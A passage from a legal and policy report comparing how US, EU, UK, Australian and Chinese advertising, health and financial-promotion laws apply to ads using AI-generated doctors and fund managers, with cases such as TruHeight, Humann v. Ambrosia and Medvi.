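Copied experts are better covered, at least if they are famous. The same FTC guidance says that making a celebrity's avatar praise a product without permission would violate the rule if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity had given a testimonial. The agency's broad reading of "celebrity" includes influencers and people who have been in the news. Many of the doctors whom advertisers copy would qualify, since sellers choose them for their fame. Mark Cuban, an investor on the television programme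 *Shark Tank*, told the FTC during the rulemaking that he had received more than 100 emails from people who had bought fake products because of ads that misused images of him and his co-stars. To be covered by the rule, an unknown GP whose face an advertiser copies would have to fit the definition of a consumer instead.

The rule is clearer about invented institutions. A business may not misrepresent that a website, organisation or entity it controls gives independent opinions about a category of products that includes its own. A seller who invents an "Institute of Metabolic Health" to recommend its capsules would probably break this provision, and so might one that runs a fake health-news site like those behind the Kilo ads. The provision fits less well if the site belongs to an affiliate that sells only advertising. It is odd that the rule covers a fake institute more clearly than a fake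 doctor, since a viewer might trust either.

The rule mostly does not cover the fund manager, because he claims no experience as a customer when he says only that the app returned 18% last year. It would apply if he added that he had moved his own pension into the app.

### What the gap costs the FTC

If the seller of the blood-sugar supplement took in $5 million before the FTC noticed the endocrinologist, the agency could prove deception under Section 5 without much difficulty, but recovering the money would be harder.

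For decades the FTC used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask federal courts to stop a practice and order refunds in the same case. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding unanimously that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not awards of money. Lower courts had ordered the payday lending business in that case to pay $1.27 billion.

If the 2024 rule doesn't apply, the FTC now has to bring two cases to get refunds. The first is an administrative case that ends in an order to stop the practice, which the seller can appeal. Once the order is final, the agency can sue for refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Inventing a doctor should easily meet that standard, so the main problem is delay. An online supplement seller can close the company and spend the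 money long before the second case begins.

If the rule does apply, the FTC can go straight to federal court for refunds, and for civil penalties if it can prove knowledge. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC issued the rule. Courts decide how to count violations, so a campaign could bring anything from a single penalty to one for every ad. Courts must also weigh factors such as the seller's ability to pay.

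During the rulemaking, a car dealers' association objected that the difficulty of obtaining money did not justify a new rule. The FTC answered that deterrence and more effective enforcement were legitimate reasons for one, and it agreed that Section 5 already prohibited the practices. The rule's main contribution is therefore its remedies, which the FTC could not use against ads with invented experts if the rule does not cover them. State attorneys general could still seek money under their own laws, such as California's False Advertising Law.

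Penalty offense notices fill part of the gap. Once the FTC has established in a contested case that a practice is deceptive, it can notify other companies of that finding, and a company that knowingly does the same thing afterwards faces civil penalties. In October 2021, six months after *AMG*, the agency sent more than 700 companies a notice about endorsements. The listed practices included falsely claiming that a third party has endorsed a product. That description covers endorsers other than consumers, and it fits the invented endocrinologist well. In a similar notice in 2023, the agency told several hundred sellers of supplements and over-the-counter medicines that they need evidence for their health claims.

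The notices are weak because the FTC has to know whom to send them to. A large supplement brand may have received one, but an affiliate who opened an account last month has not, and neither has the offshore company behind the trading app. The FTC can send a notice once it finds them, but the penalties then apply only to what they do after receiving it.

Warning letters under the 2024 rule have a similar use. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template dated 22 December, tells recipients what the rule prohibits and that the agency can seek civil penalties. A company that continues the prohibited conduct after receiving one would struggle to argue that it didn't know about the rule.

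### TruHeight, the NAD and Humann

The FTC used the 2024 rule against a supplement company in April 2026, in a case that involved no AI experts. It accused Vanilla Chip LLC, which sells TruHeight supplements, and its two owners of claiming without adequate evidence that the products make children and teenagers taller. According to the complaint, employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website under the names of supposed customers. The complaint also accuses the company of offering free products in return for five-star reviews and using bot profiles, posing as real people, to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages.

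The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that one employee-written review in the TruHeight case described a growth spurt of twelve inches in six months. It also reports that TruHeight's "clinical evidence" was a single company-sponsored study of 32 participants over six months, and that the FTC criticised the study's size, length, randomisation and controls.

The settlement includes a $4 million judgment, of which the company and its owners must pay $750,000. The FTC suspended the rest because they could not afford it. The final order also bars them from falsely representing that a reviewer exists. Each later breach could cost them up to $53,088.

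The TruHeight case shows that the FTC will use the "does not exist" part of the rule against a supplement seller, but the fake people in that case were customers, which is the situation the rule describes. If TruHeight had replaced them with one invented paediatrician, the charge about unproven height claims would have been just as strong, but the charge under the rule would have depended on whether she had said anything about using the product or seeing it work. The order's clause on fake people also refers to reviewers, so the FTC would more likely rely on the clause about health claims to stop an invented paediatrician.

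The advertising industry's National Advertising Division (NAD) hears complaints from competitors and opens some cases itself. It cannot fine anyone, but it can refer companies that ignore it to the FTC. In August 2026, after the *New York Times* investigation, an NAD official told MediaPost that an avatar cannot have used a product. This was a press comment, not a ruling, and the argument fits avatars posing as customers better than those posing as doctors, since an endocrinologist can recommend a supplement without having taken it. Section 255.3 does require her to have evaluated it, which an avatar cannot have done.

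The most direct test of AI doctors in a US court is the competitor's lawsuit over Rosabella's videos. Humann, which sells the beetroot supplement SuperBeets, sued Ambrosia Brands in February 2026. According to 404 Media, Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads, and that all or nearly all the "doctors" in the videos Humann cites were AI-generated and fictitious. In one post from June 2025, someone in scrubs introduces a figure in a white coat, who promotes the products. Humann also says that Ambrosia coached creators in a private Discord channel and paid them commission on sales.

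In the filings that 404 Media describes, Ambrosia argues that Humann has alleged no facts plausibly showing that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to the creators' conduct. Some public evidence makes that argument harder to sustain. The company's founder describes himself in one video as a lead coach on the Rosabella server and boasts of paying creators more than $400,000 in a month. A job advertisement under the Rosabella brand asked for someone to produce ten AI videos a day "following our preset scripts and styles". Under FTC staff guidance, businesses should not supply the text of a testimonial unless they have a reasonable basis to think it is true of the speaker, but Humann, as a private company, can't sue under the FTC's rule.

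Humann also has to show that the ads harmed it. Companies usually bring such cases under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue when false advertising damages their sales or reputation. According to 404 Media, Humann argues that false claims about Rosabella undermine confidence in other beetroot products, including its own. That seems harder to prove than lost customers. A judge could also decide the case on harm, or on whether Ambrosia controlled the creators, without ruling on AI doctors. The court had apparently not ruled on these arguments when 404 Media covered the case.

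### The EU: a false credential is a misleading action

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't mention AI, and mostly doesn't need to. Article 6 prohibits a practice that contains false information about certain subjects, or is likely to deceive the average consumer about them, if it is likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. These subjects include the results to be expected from the product, any statement about its approval, and the identity and qualifications of the trader or the trader's agent.

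The ad with the invented endocrinologist gives false information on several of these points. It presents a doctor's approval that no doctor gave, and viewers may take her for the seller's representative, with qualifications she lacks. The authorities can demand evidence for the blood-sugar claim and treat it as inaccurate if the seller has none. The directive also covers the affiliate, because its definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf. If an ad is aimed at a group that is especially vulnerable because of illness or age, courts consider its effect on an average member of that group.

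The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that they affect consumers' decisions. The blacklist does not clearly cover invented experts. One item bans false claims that a public or private body has endorsed a product, which would catch an invented institute but probably not an individual doctor, much as in the US. Another, added in 2019, bans "false consumer reviews or endorsements", but it is unclear whether "consumer" also modifies "endorsements". A third, on traders who pretend not to be acting commercially, might cover a fake doctor's account that offers seemingly independent health tips. An ad that falsely claims a product cures diabetes is blacklisted whoever presents it.

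Enforcement varies between countries. In Germany, where the first test ad also runs, competitors and consumer associations bring many of the cases in the civil courts. They would not need Humann's theory about damaged confidence to get an order stopping the ad, because German law lets competitors seek an injunction without first proving a financial loss. For infringements that national authorities pursue jointly across borders, the directive requires the maximum fine to be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

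The directive covers financial services, so it applies to the fund manager as well. His career is a false qualification, and the 18% is a claim about results. Unlike US law after *AMG*, the directive also requires member states to let consumers harmed by an unfair practice seek compensation or end the contract, though this helps only if they can find the seller.

### The UK: the advertiser has to produce the doctor

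In April 2025 the UK replaced its version of the EU rules with provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The act's ban on misleading actions is a little wider than the EU's because it covers false information about a product, a trader or "any other matter relevant to a transactional decision". It therefore doesn't matter whether an invented doctor counts as the seller's agent, since her existence and her recommendation are plainly relevant to buying the supplement. The act's specific ban on fake reviews is narrower, and applies to consumer reviews that are falsely presented as reflecting a person's genuine experience.

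The act also gave the Competition and Markets Authority the power to decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first. Unlike the FTC, the authority can fine a business for a first offence under the general ban and doesn't need a separate rule about testimonials.

The UK advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies to online and other non-broadcast ads, has perhaps the most practical rule in any of these systems. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence that an endorsement is genuine, unless it is obviously fictitious, and contact details for the person who gave it. The ASA can therefore ask the advertiser for the endocrinologist's contact details instead of searching medical registers or analysing the video for signs of AI. An ad that copies a real doctor fails the same test, because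 the doctor would deny having given the endorsement.

The exception for obviously fictitious endorsements resembles the American exception for dramatisations, and it raises the same argument about labels. A caption that a viewer could miss would hardly make a realistic doctor "obviously" fictitious. South Korea, also in the first test case, has dealt with AI-made endorsers more directly in its endorsement guidelines.

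The ASA can't fine advertisers. It publishes rulings, asks platforms to take ads down and can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service. A supplement brand that sells in British shops has reason to comply, but the trading app's offshore owner probably wouldn't answer the letter asking for the fund manager's phone number. The ASA defers to the Financial Conduct Authority on most questions about whether the investment itself is lawful.

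## Do health advertising bans and pre-clearance stop synthetic doctors?

Many countries ban advertisers from using doctors to sell medicines, and some also require ads to be approved before they run (pre-clearance). The bans in Europe, Australia and China probably all cover invented doctors, although legislators mostly had real ones in mind. Pre-clearance would stop ads with invented doctors more reliably, but the sellers who make them seldom submit their ads.

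### Can an ad refer to a recommendation that nobody made?

The EU's main medicines law, Directive 2001/83, allows companies to advertise non-prescription medicines to the public under certain conditions. Article 90 bans these ads from containing material that "refers to a recommendation by scientists, health professionals" or people whose fame could encourage consumption. The UK has the same ban in *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*.

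If the invented endocrinologist recommends an indigestion tablet, the seller could argue that the ad doesn't refer to a health professional's recommendation because no health professional made one. This argument is weak because both laws regulate what the ad refers to, and an ad can refer to a recommendation that no one made.

EU courts also interpret a law in light of its purpose. The Advocate General's opinion in *Gintec*, a case about ginseng products, explains that legislators feared excessive or ill-considered medicine advertising could harm public health. Banning real doctors from these adverts while allowing forged ones would serve that purpose badly. But no court seems to have ruled on an invented doctor. In the UK a breach is a criminal offence, so a judge might read the ban more narrowly.

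As with the FTC's Guides, the seller has a better argument if the doctor is unmistakably a character. Germany avoided this dispute until 2012 because its health advertising law banned pictures of people in the working clothes of the medical professions, regardless of who wore them, much like the American networks' "Persons in White" rule. Parliament dropped the ban partly to bring German law into line with the directive. It could not easily restore the ban for medicines, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Gintec* in 2007 that member states may add restrictions on medicine advertising only where the directive lets them.

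Poland deals with impostors more explicitly. Its medicines law bars presenters who suggest that they have medical training, whether or not they do. For supplements, *Deepfake In Advertisements For Dietary Supplements* (Furmańska, 2026) points to a 2019 industry code that prohibits using the image or recommendation of "a real or fictitious doctor". The code has little hold over sellers who never signed it, but a law that copied the word "fictitious" would clearly cover synthetic doctors.

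Besides banning claimed testimony from health professionals, Spain has a criminal law that could apply. Maldita.es points out that Article 403 of the Penal Code punishes people who perform acts reserved for a profession, such as medicine, without the required degree. The penalty is heavier if they also publicly claim to have the qualification. In some convictions, Spain's Supreme Court has noted that the defendant staged a scene to make people believe they were dealing with a doctor. Many of the AI accounts stage similar scenes, with a consulting room and a patient on a stretcher. But recommending a supplement in a video may not count as an act reserved for doctors, and prosecutors would first have to find the person running the account.

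### Supplements have their own ban

Most synthetic doctors sell supplements, which EU law treats as food, so the ban in the medicines directive usually doesn't apply to them. Article 12 of Regulation 1924/2006, the EU's law on nutrition and health claims, separately bans health claims for food that "make reference to recommendations of individual doctors or health professionals". Great Britain kept the regulation after Brexit, and the UK advertising code has a matching rule.

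This is probably the easiest way for British and German authorities to act against the first test ad. The endocrinologist makes a health claim by linking the capsule to blood sugar, and she says that she recommends it to her patients. The ad would break the rule even if she were real and the EU permitted the blood-sugar claim. Sellers of chromium supplements, for example, may say that chromium contributes to normal blood glucose levels. An official needs little evidence beyond a copy of the ad. The regulation makes an exception for some national medical associations and health charities, but an "Institute of Metabolic Health" invented by the seller would not qualify.

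The rule has applied since 2007, but doctors still appear in supplement ads. Reset Tech's sample includes named, real medical professionals, although health claims in that market may not cite even one. The sellers either don't know the rule or don't expect anyone to enforce it.

### Australia's rule on posing as a health expert

Section 24 of Australia's *Therapeutic Goods (Therapeutic Goods Advertising Code) Instrument 2021* bars current and former health practitioners, health professionals and medical researchers from endorsing medicines and medical devices in advertising, "whether expressly or by implication". A separate item bars endorsements by anyone who "represents themselves as being qualified or trained to diagnose, treat or prevent disease".

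Real qualifications are irrelevant under the separate item. The regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), gives two examples in its guidance. Jack, a blogger and "health guru" who claims to have healed many people, may not recommend a vitamin, and Matt, a personal trainer who claims to treat injuries, may not endorse a pain-relief device. Presenting an AI character as an endocrinologist is a much bolder claim than either of theirs.

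However, the item refers to a "person", and an avatar is not a person. A regulator could answer that the human who writes the avatar's lines is the person posing as qualified. It could also rely on the words "by implication", since the ad implies that a practitioner has endorsed the product. Sharon Givoni's *AI, the TGA and social media advertising for therapeutic goods in Australia*, a lawyer's guide for health brands, discusses an animated GP called "Dr Ava" who promotes a prescription treatment. Givoni thinks that fine print would not remove the impression that a health professional is endorsing the product, and that the ad could be more problematic than one with a real doctor.

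Many ads also breach the Code's testimonial rules, whether or not avatars are treated as a separate issue. An advertiser must verify the identity of the person giving a testimonial, which is impossible if that person doesn't exist. The TGA defines a testimonial to include claims of having used a product while caring for someone else, so "My patients' readings fell within a month" probably counts. The Code also bans testimonials from anyone paid to market the goods, so an affiliate on commission couldn't lawfully say "I take it myself every morning", in person or through an avatar.

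The TGA treats linked pages as part of the ad, which would help against a network like Kilo's, with its imitation health-news sites. Under the TGA's social media guidance, businesses are responsible for AI-generated content they publish and may be responsible for what influencers post on their behalf. Each day an unlawful ad stays up may count as a new breach. Breaking the Code can be a criminal offence or lead to civil penalties, according to McCullough Robertson's *Influencing for profit*.

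Fake doctors still reach Australians. AAP FactCheck's *AI doctors targeting Australians on Facebook* found none of the supposed doctors it investigated on the national register of practitioners, and some promoted medicines with false claims of approval. People in Nigeria, Afghanistan and Mozambique managed one of the pages. The TGA's *Improvements to the Therapeutic Goods Advertising Code* (2026), a consultation on selected parts of the Code, suggests new rules for advertising AI software that works as a medical device, but none for AI characters in ads.

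### Why the product's legal class matters

The endocrinologist's script could be lawful or unlawful depending on the product's ingredients and how it is labelled. Companies may not advertise prescription medicines to the public in the EU, the UK or Australia, so an ad for one would be illegal there even without the doctor. Non-prescription medicines fall under the endorsement bans. Supplements fall under the food rule in Europe, while in Australia most vitamin and herbal capsules count as therapeutic goods and come under the Code. In the US, a supplement seller may use a doctor if she is real, qualified and has properly evaluated the product.

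The largest gaps in Europe are in the rules for cosmetics and medical devices. EU cosmetics law doesn't ban professional recommendations, so a real dermatologist may praise an anti-wrinkle cream, and an ad with an invented one breaks only the general rules against misleading people. EU device law prohibits misleading claims but has no equivalent of Article 90's ban on professional recommendations, which matters for products like the fake glucose monitors that Which? investigated. The UK has a similar division. The ASA explains that the general health section of the UK code covers devices, treatments and beauty products, but CAP, the committee that writes the code, advises that health professionals should not endorse medicines.

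The claims in an ad can also change a product's legal class. EU and UK law treats a product as a medicine if the seller presents it as treating or preventing disease. If the endocrinologist says that the capsule treats diabetes, it legally becomes an unlicensed medicine, and UK regulations prohibit advertising it. If she says that it "supports healthy blood sugar", it stays a food under more lenient rules, though the ad still conflicts with Article 12.

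The medicines rules may apply to affiliates even if they are independent of the seller. In *Damgaard* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Danish journalist who wrote on his website that a rosehip powder relieved joint pain. Denmark did not allow the powder to be sold as a medicine. The court held that information spread by a third party can be advertising even if the third party acts on its own initiative and has no link to the manufacturer or seller. It left the national court to decide whether the journalist's statements were advertising. Claims by an affiliate who is paid for each sale are much easier to classify as advertising.

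Clinics need different rules because their ads can hardly leave out the doctors whose services they sell. In the UK, a clinic may introduce its own staff but can break the medicines rules by naming a prescription drug. CAP cites a 2012 ruling against a spa whose ad promoted Botox and named a dental surgeon. South Korea allows only medical institutions and practitioners to advertise medical services, so an affiliate who invents a doctor for a clinic breaks the law simply by advertising the clinic. It also bans patients' treatment stories that could mislead people about results. China bans ads in which patients or medical staff vouch for a clinic.

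### Who sees the ad before it runs

A competent reviewer could probably stop the first test ad in a few minutes by asking for the endocrinologist's registration number and written consent, but the table shows that the ad is unlikely to reach a reviewer.

| System | Ads covered | Reviewer | Would an affiliate's social media video go through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Television ads, and consumer ads for non-prescription medicines from members of the trade body PAGB | Clearcast for television, PAGB for its members, and the medicines regulator in selected cases | Almost never |
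| Canada | Consumer ads for non-prescription medicines and natural health products | Independent agencies such as Ad Standards | Rarely, because submission is voluntary |
| France | Ads for medicines | ANSM, the medicines regulator | Only if the product is a medicine and its maker applies |
| South Korea | Ads for health functional foods, and clinic ads in the larger media | Industry and professional bodies | The law requires it, but a seller can ignore the law |
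| Australia, until 2020 | Ads for non-prescription medicines in print, broadcast, cinema and outdoor media | The TGA and industry bodies | No, because the system did not cover the internet |
| China | Ads for medical services, medicines, devices and health foods | Provincial authorities | The law requires it, but a seller can ignore the law |

The British system works well for the companies inside it. Broadcasters rely on Clearcast and would refuse an uncleared commercial, and a large medicine company has a reputation and a PAGB membership to protect. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, can also demand to see ads in advance, usually for newly licensed products or after a breach. Nobody has similar power over an affiliate with a Facebook account or a supplement seller outside the trade association.

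Canada's agencies cover more products, because "natural health products" include most vitamins and herbal remedies. Health Canada, the regulator, encourages companies to use the agencies and can act against an unlawful ad afterwards. France's review is compulsory and covers ads to both doctors and the public, according to EUPATI's *European Legislation*, a training course for patients. It does not cover the supplement in the first test ad.

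Australia ended compulsory approval in July 2020. A government-commissioned review had recommended in 2015 relying more on self-regulation and on action after publication, and Parliament strengthened the TGA's penalties when it set the end date. Ending approval probably made little difference to synthetic doctors, because the old system required approval for a vitamin ad in a magazine but not for the same words on a website.

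Compulsory review also raises free speech objections. In 2018 South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the review of health functional food ads as censorship, because the government had too much control over the reviewing body. Industry bodies now review the ads under a new law, and the country's 2026 bans on AI-generated experts add to that review. A similar system in the US would face a First Amendment challenge.

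The best argument for pre-clearance is that it simplifies enforcement even when sellers ignore it. If every supplement ad needs an approval number, an ad without one is unlawful whatever it claims and whoever appears in it. A platform could check for a number automatically, which is much easier than deciding whether a face is real or a claim is true. Sellers could still say the product is ordinary food, or copy a number from another ad, so the platform would need access to the reviewers' records.

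### China bans endorsers, but is an avatar one?

China uses both designs. Article 46 of its Advertising Law requires authorities to review ads for medical services, medicines, medical devices and health foods before publication. Health foods are supplements that the state has registered or recorded for specific functions. Provincial market or drug regulators review the product ads, and health authorities review ads for clinics. The published ad must match the approved version, so an affiliate who puts a new avatar into an approved video needs new approval.

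Article 16 prohibits ads for medical services, medicines and devices from using an endorser to recommend or vouch for them. Article 18 does the same for health foods. These bans cover any endorser, including an ordinary customer, while Article 90 in the EU covers only experts and celebrities.

Read literally, the ban doesn't cover a medicine ad with an AI doctor, because the ad has no endorser as the law defines one. Article 2 defines an endorser as a natural person, legal person or other organisation, other than the advertiser, that recommends or vouches for goods or services in its own name or image. An invented doctor is not a person or an organisation, and she has no name or image of her own in the legal sense. If the seller created her, her words are also the seller's.

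Regulators could treat the company that operates the avatar, such as a livestreaming agency, as the endorser when it is separate from the seller. This reading is strained because viewers see the doctor's name and image, not the agency's. A real doctor whose likeness is copied doesn't fit the definition of an endorser either. She is a natural person, but she has recommended nothing, and calling her an endorser would expose a victim to penalties meant for people who take money to promote products.

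The review rules that took effect in 2020 largely fill this gap. They prohibit ads for medicines, devices and health foods from using the name or image of doctors, pharmacists, experts or patients to recommend or vouch for the product. An AI-generated woman in a white coat is fairly clearly being used as the image of a doctor, even if she has no legal personality. The Advertising Law also prohibits ads for these products from guaranteeing results, and it treats any ad that deceives consumers with false content as false advertising.

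The gap in the definition still weakens deterrence. Chinese law requires endorsers to have used the product they promote, and it fines those who knowingly endorse a false ad and bars them from endorsing for three years. These penalties make real celebrities careful, but an avatar has no career to lose, and the seller can generate another one the same day.

State media have avoided the definition. A *People's Daily* commentary, *“AI假医生”带货，这病得治* (2026), asks whether a digital figure with no physical sensations is entitled to endorse medicines or health products. It relies on the general bans on false advertising and a 2023 rule against disguising medical ads as health education, and does not cite the ban on endorsers. It also says that an "AI-generated" label does not remove liability. The state broadcaster's news service, CCTV News, makes the same point in the headline of its report *AI医生带货卖药！“AI生成”不是免责的“挡箭牌*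 (2026). The legal position of a labelled synthetic doctor is therefore more settled in China than in the EU, at least in the authorities' view.

The *People's Daily* describes a shift from AI copies of real experts to invented ones. Earlier ads used copies of the infectious disease specialist Zhang Wenhong to sell protein bars and of Zhang Boli, a well-known specialist in traditional Chinese medicine, to sell skin-whitening products. In newer ads, one invented avatar points at medicines on a shelf and promises to cure blocked blood vessels for good, and another sits in a consulting room and says it has tried the product.

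Enforcement has been vigorous but hard to measure. In April 2025, China's internet regulator began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, including impersonation. The same year, market regulators in Beijing penalised a company that had used an AI copy of the state television presenter Li Zimeng to sell fish oil with medical claims. Because the case involved a copied presenter and an ordinary food, neither the ban on endorsers nor compulsory review was central to it. The commentary of October 2026 names no seller penalised for using an invented doctor. According to it, platforms delete videos one at a time while the operators return with new faces and accounts, and investigators often cannot tell who made the avatar, runs the account or received the money. It also proposes requiring the makers of AI tools to have them refuse requests for doctors who sell products.

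### Medvi and the American alternative

The US doesn't ban doctors from medicine ads and allows companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public. Federal law generally prevents the FDA from requiring advance approval of prescription drug ads, except in extraordinary circumstances. Companies send the FDA their promotional material when they first use it, and the agency can object afterwards. The FTC handles most advertising of non-prescription medicines and supplements.

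Medvi, a telehealth company founded by Matthew Gallagher in Los Angeles, shows how this works with fake doctors. It markets compounded versions of weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide. Pharmacies mix these versions, and the FDA has not approved them. Other companies supply the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025, according to a New York Times profile quoted in Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*.

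On 20 February 2026 the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter about claims on the website medvi.io. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reports that the agency's two main charges were that the site falsely suggested Medvi compounded the drugs itself, and that claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. The agency warned of possible seizure or an injunction and said its list of violations might not be complete. Medvi replied in April that the site belonged to an affiliate marketing agency and that Medvi had never received a letter from the FDA. The letter, however, is addressed to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" and carries a Medvi email address.

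Neither charge concerned fake doctors. They appear to have been part of a wider campaign against sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs, since Moon, Alkire and Close list about 30 telehealth companies that received letters. The FDA sent one of these, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), on the same day, after reviewing that company's website in December. It sent 25 more in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). In a June letter to another seller, Ready Med, the agency made almost the same two complaints, about the name on the pictured vials and the phrase "same active ingredient".

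The allegations about doctors come from journalists. On 3 April Buntz's publication searched Meta's ad archive for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active ads, many of them on pages with apparently invented physicians. "Dr. Robert Whitworth" promoted an erectile dysfunction product from a page that was classed as an entertainment website and listed a Montana address that doesn't seem to exist. Other personas included "Professor Albust Dongledore", and several read identical scripts. Business Insider traced the page of a "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD" to an Angolan phone number and found that it had previously belonged to a gospel musician.

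Gallagher told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising went through affiliates. He said the company's policy was to disclose when an actor or AI was portraying a doctor, or to avoid such portrayals, and that it worked to remove affiliates' ads that broke the policy. The number of active ads fell from more than 5,000 to about 2,800 after the reporters contacted him. How many of the fake doctors Medvi made or knew about is unclear, but the company had at least foreseen the practice, because its own website warned that people in its ads "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". A customer who saw Dr. Whitworth on Facebook would have had to go to that website and scroll to the bottom to learn that he might not be a doctor.

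On X, Gallagher compared the AI doctors to the stock photos that marketers have long used. The comparison is partly fair for an anonymous figure in a white coat on a web page, but not for a Facebook page with a name, a medical title and an address, because those are factual claims about a person. Germany's old ban on white coats in health advertising would have made the stock photo unlawful too.

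The FDA could have objected to Whitworth's ads without a ban on doctors in advertising. A compounded drug is misbranded under section 502(bb) of the federal drug law if its advertising is "false or misleading in any particular", and a made-up physician seems to meet that test. The agency may not have seen the ads, since its letter concerned a website, or it may have preferred charges it could repeat to dozens of companies.

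All advertising of prescription weight-loss drugs to the public is illegal in Australia, so regulators there would not have had to consider the synthetic doctors. The TGA has fined telehealth businesses and individuals more than A$300,000 in total for allegedly advertising these drugs on their websites.

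## Do financial promotion rules reach an invented adviser?

Financial promotion rules reach an invented adviser in all the main markets, although usually by regulating the business behind the ad. Financial law mostly restricts who may make or approve an ad, whereas health law often restricts who may appear in one, which leads to arguments about whether an invented doctor counts as a doctor. If the seller of the trading app in the second test case has no licence, its ad is unlawful whether the "former fund manager" is an avatar, an actor or a real former fund manager.

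That makes the law simpler than it is for supplements, but regulators can enforce it only against sellers they can find. A licensed firm that uses an AI presenter has to follow detailed rules on disclosure and records, and its regulator can inspect its files. An unlicensed offshore seller breaks the law by advertising at all, but it can often ignore enforcement.

### Section 21 in the UK

Section 21 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits businesses from communicating an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity unless they are authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. "Communicate" includes causing a communication to be made. The offender is therefore whoever scripted the invented fund manager and paid to run the ad, and a court does not have to decide the character's legal status. This avoids the doubt over whether China's ban on endorsers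 covers avatars. An affiliate on commission can commit the same offence as the seller. The section also applies to ads from abroad if they can have an effect in the UK.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Defendants have a defence if they can show that they reasonably believed an authorised firm had approved the ad, or that they took all reasonable precautions. If a customer signed a contract because of an unlawful promotion, it is normally unenforceable against them, and they can claim their money back without proving that the fund manager was fake or that the 18% was false. To recover it, though, they need a seller with money that a British court can reach.

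The app's owner could ask an authorised firm to approve the ad. Since February 2024 such a firm has needed specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to approve other parties' promotions, with some exceptions, such as those of companies in its own group. The firm must satisfy itself that the ad is fair, clear and not misleading, so it would have to ask who the fund manager was and which accounts showed the 18%. This amounts to pre-clearance by a reviewer that risks its own licence. As with medicines, a seller who has invented an expert has a strong reason not to apply.

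The FCA (2024) describes its promotion rules for authorised firms as "technology neutral" in guidance on social media that also covers influencers. Each promotion has to comply on its own (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes new webpage on risk warnings for mainstream investments*, 2025). A firm therefore can't put the 18% in a video and the risks on a linked page, though an ad that only promotes its brand needs no risk information. The FCA says firms are "on the hook" for all their promotions (quoted in Financial Reporter, *FCA launches new guidance for financial services advertising*).

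Technology-neutral rules don't become outdated when the technology changes, but they leave firms unsure about details. A firm that gives its synthetic presenter an invented career in fund management is plainly misleading people. A firm whose unnamed synthetic presenter reads out accurate product information is probably complying with the financial rules, even if it doesn't disclose that the presenter is AI.

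### The SEC's conditions for endorsements

The US has no equivalent of section 21 that covers every financial ad. Investment advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state. Brokers register with the SEC and usually join FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Advisers and brokers have separate advertising rules.

Until 2021 the SEC banned testimonials in advisers' ads. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), usually called the marketing rule, allows testimonials from clients and endorsements from other people. The ad must disclose clearly and prominently whether the speaker is a client, whether anyone paid for the statement, and any material conflict of interest. The adviser must have a reasonable basis for believing that the endorsement complies with the rule. The adviser also needs a written agreement with any promoter who receives more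 than $1,000 in a year, and may not pay promoters with certain criminal or disciplinary records.

These conditions fit an invented adviser poorly. The rule defines an endorsement as a statement by a "person", which in the SEC's glossary means an individual or a company, and an avatar is neither. An avatar also earns nothing, so if it counts as the endorser, the firm needs no written agreement. The check on promoters' records is meaningless because an invented adviser has no record to check. (SEC staff relaxed that check slightly for real promoters in January 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC drops new marketing rule guidance for testimonials, net-performance modeling* (2026).) However, an affiliate who makes the avatar and takes a commission is a person, so the conditions could apply to them.

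This gap matters little to the SEC, though the same kind of gap in the FTC's 2024 testimonials rule could deprive the FTC of its quickest route to refunds and penalties. The SEC's marketing rule also prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and material claims that the adviser has no reasonable basis to think it can substantiate on demand. The claims about the fund manager's career breach both prohibitions, and the SEC can seek penalties for breaches of any part of the rule.

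The 18% figure would be a problem even if the manager were real. An adviser that advertises a return before fees must show the return after fees at least as prominently. For most portfolios, the adviser must also give results for one, five and ten years, or for the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter. If no actual portfolio earned the 18%, the figure is "hypothetical performance". An adviser may use such figures only if it has policies to ensure that they are relevant to the intended audience's financial situation, which is hard to do for an ad that anyone on Instagram might see. In August 2023 the SEC brought its first case under the rule against Titan, an adviser with a popular app. Titan had advertised annualised returns of up to 2,700% for a crypto strategy by assuming that the returns of its first three weeks would continue for a year, and it paid more than $1 million to settle.

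The marketing rule applies to advisers that are registered with the SEC or required to be, so an offshore adviser can't avoid it just by failing to register. It doesn't apply to advisers that register only with a state.

Some registered firms also fail to disclose endorsements properly. The SEC's *Additional Observations Regarding Advisers’ Compliance with the Advisers Act Marketing Rule* (2025) describes disclosures hidden behind links or set in smaller, paler type than the endorsement. Some advisers disclosed that they paid influencers but left out the terms, and some didn't realise that their arrangements involved endorsements at all. The law firm Stradley Ronon counted only one enforcement action under the rule between the change of administration and that December 2025 alert. It suggests that the SEC may be leaving technical breaches to its examiners, though inventing an expert would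 be more than a technical breach.

### FINRA, AI and approval before use

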